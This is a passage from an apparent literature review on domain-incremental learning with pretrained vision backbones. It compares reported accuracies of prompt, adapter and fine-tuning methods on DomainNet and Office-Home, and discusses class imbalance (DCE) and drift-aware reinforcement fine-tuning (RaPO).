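The scores below are final accuracies over all domains, written as DomainNet / Office-Home, and can be compared fairly only within a column. SLCA fine-tunes the whole backbone at a reduced learning rate, then readjusts the classifier using stored feature statistics for each class.

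| | Oh and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | *Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21k then ImageNet-1k | ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21k then ImageNet-1k | ViT-B/14, DINOv2 |
| Domain order | One fixed order, five seeds | Mean of five orders | One fixed order, three seeds |
| Frozen, class averages | – | 44.1 / 75.7 | – |
| Frozen, linear classifier trained on all domains jointly | 64.1 / 87.0 | – | – |
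| CODA-Prompt | 50.6 / 86.6 | 60.0 / 85.1 | 53.6 / 87.2 |
| S-iPrompt | 65.8 / 87.0 | 60.5 / 80.5 | – |
| SOYO | 69.9 / 85.1 | – | 51.2 / 72.3 |
| CONEC-LoRA | 68.2 / 87.8 | – | – |
| Lamarck | 69.5 / 88.5 | – | – |
| DUCT | 60.0 / 88.9 | 67.0 / 86.9 | 66.4 / 87.2 |
| Drift-adaptive preservation | – | – | 61.8 / 87.8 |
| SLCA | 68.0 / 90.1 | – | – |

The same method's results can differ by almost 19 points between columns, a larger gap than between any two add-on methods with separate modules in the same column. On DomainNet, DUCT beats S-iPrompt by 6.5 points in the second column but loses to it by 5.8 in the first, so it is unclear from the literature which is better. The first-column results use a smaller merging constant for DUCT (0.25, from its released code) and a single domain order, either of which could affect the comparison.

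SOYO's 51.2% in the last column is suspiciously low. Average forgetting there was only 2.0 points, so its best accuracy on each domain averaged about 53%. When Oh and colleagues ran SOYO, it averaged 71.0% right after training on each domain. CODA-Prompt reached about 71% at that point in both papers. The low SOYO score therefore reflects poor learning in that setup, not forgetting, and the untuned baseline exaggerates the new method's advantage.

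SLCA trains all 86 million weights, yet it had the best Office-Home score in its column and finished within 2 points of the best on DomainNet, which complicates the case for freezing. Slow fine-tuning with a repaired classifier is a strong baseline that many papers on prompts leave out.

### How much the frozen model already knows

SimpleCIL, which uses frozen features, scored about 11 points below DUCT on Office-Home and 23 points below it on DomainNet. Its scores understate what the frozen network offers, because a class average is a crude classifier. A linear classifier trained on similar frozen features, with all domains available at once, reached 87.0% on Office-Home. S-iPrompt also scored 87.0% there, so its prompts showed no visible gain over the frozen features. SLCA, the best method in the column, scored 3.2 points higher.

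There is more room for improvement on DomainNet, where SOYO and Lamarck beat the linear classifier by 5 to 6 points and adapters help most on doodles. On CDDB-Hard, Lamarck scored 92.9%, against 80.6% for the linear classifier. Telling real images from generated ones is far from what ImageNet pretraining teaches, so further training helps more.

The linear classifier is trained on all domains at once, which domain-incremental learning does not allow. But it takes little compute to run, and if a method does not beat it, the results show only that the method preserved the pretrained features. These features may also benefit from overlap between the pretraining data and the test images, as discussed earlier for PACS.

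### Unequal numbers of images per class

S-Prompts isolates each domain completely, which prevents forgetting but also prevents later domains from helping earlier ones. This is a drawback when some classes are rare. On PACS, a sketch add-on would learn the house class from about 80 drawings and gain nothing from the houses in later domains.

*Addressing Imbalanced Domain-Incremental Learning through Dual-Balance Collaborative Experts* measured this trade-off on the first domain of DomainNet. L2P, which shares its prompts across domains, improved on the rare classes as training went on but forgot much of what it had learned about the common ones. S-iPrompt retained the common classes but did not improve on the rare ones. The paper's method, DCE, is designed to improve on the rare classes while retaining the common ones.

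DCE trains three small classifiers per domain on top of the frozen network. The first uses the ordinary loss and favours common classes. During training, the second adds log p_c to the score of each class c, where p_c is the share of images in that class, and the third adds 2 log p_c. Both drop this term at test time.

In the PACS sketches, a class with 700 images is 8.75 times as common as houses, and the natural logarithm of 8.75 is about 2.2. To fit the training data despite the handicap, the second classifier has to score houses about 2.2 points higher, relative to that class, than an ordinary classifier would. A drawing that an ordinary classifier scores 1 point lower for "house" than for "horse" would then be classified as a house by a margin of 1.2 points. The third classifier shifts the scores toward houses by 4.3 points, which helps on rare classes but hurts on common ones.

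A selector then learns to weight the classifiers from all domains so far, which number twelve on PACS after four stages. It trains on synthetic features drawn in equal numbers per class from the stored mean and covariance of each class in each domain. Because the weights are soft, classifying a sketch of a person can also use the photo classifiers. This could help on PACS because people make up at least a tenth of the photos but only 4% of the sketches.

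DCE outperformed L2P and S-iPrompt in the DomainNet test, with less forgetting of common classes and better accuracy on rare ones. Its benchmarks have deliberately uneven class sizes, so its scores do not belong in the table above. The paper also does not establish whether the gain comes from the three losses or the soft mixing. A simpler first test on PACS would be to keep S-iPrompt and train each domain's classifier with the second loss alone.

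### Reinforcement fine-tuning of vision-language models

A vision-language model outputs text, so it needs no classifier layer. Lou and colleagues fine-tuned one, Qwen2-VL-2B, by reinforcement learning. The model generates a group of answers for each image, and a rule gives each answer a reward, here 1 if it names the right class. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, with the difference divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

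When every answer in a group is correct, all the advantages are zero, so the method favors none of them. But the answers affect retention differently. Lou and colleagues measured how much more probable each answer had become since the previous task, averaged over its words, and found large differences between equally correct answers. In two crude experiments, they reduced forgetting by cancelling the reward for correct answers whose probability had risen more than average, and made it worse by cancelling the reward for those whose probability had risen less.

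Their method, RaPO, turns this into a smooth bonus:

total reward = task reward + λ · exp(−α · drift)

Drift counts as zero when the answer has become less probable, so the model cannot get a bonus for being uncertain. Suppose λ is 0.5, α is 1, and two correct answers have drifts of 0.1 and 0.7. Their total rewards are 1.45 and 1.25, so the first now has a positive advantage and the second a negative one. A wrong answer with no drift gets only 0.5, so the bonus cannot raise its reward above that of a correct answer.

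RaPO also replaces the standard deviation of the current batch with a running average that carries over from one task to the next, which evens out the size of the advantages. Near the end of a task, most answers are correct and the rewards barely vary, so using the batch's standard deviation inflates the advantages. At the start of the next task, the rewards vary widely, so using it shrinks the advantages just when the model needs to learn quickly.

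Lou and colleagues tested RaPO in five settings, including image classification and object detection with changing domains, and report leading results with much less forgetting. The evidence that drift causes forgetting comes from class-incremental learning on ImageNet-R, with five labelled images per class. Because of that setup and the size of the model, the results can't be compared with the DomainNet scores in the table. Choosing the least disruptive of several correct answers requires a model that can give the same answer in many ways, so the idea has no direct counterpart for a network with seven output scores.

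### Using these methods on PACS

SOYO, DUCT, Lamarck and drift-adaptive preservation all have results on some of DomainNet, Office-Home, CORe50 and CDDB-Hard, but none has results on PACS. Office-Home is probably the best guide to how they would perform on PACS, since it also has four domains and a similar number of images. PACS has only seven everyday classes, so a frozen ViT-B/16 may leave even less room for improvement there than the few points it leaves on Office-Home. With gaps that small, telling two good methods apart would require testing them on many domain orders.

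The room for improvement on PACS is likely to be in sketches, and an experiment can measure it in three steps that need little computation. The first step uses a frozen backbone with class averages. The second uses a frozen backbone with a linear classifier for each domain and the Mahalanobis rule to choose between them, which is S-iPrompt without its prompts and with a better selector. The third adds adapters to the later blocks. If the second step already matches joint training of the same network, a more elaborate method has no forgetting left to remove.

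The Mahalanobis rule needs enough images to estimate a 768 × 768 covariance matrix. On Office-Home, it sent more images to later add-ons when fitted on 128 images per domain than on 64, because 128 per domain gives only 512 images in total, too few for 768 dimensions. Photos, the smallest PACS domain, has about 1,300 training images, so even the first stage provides enough.
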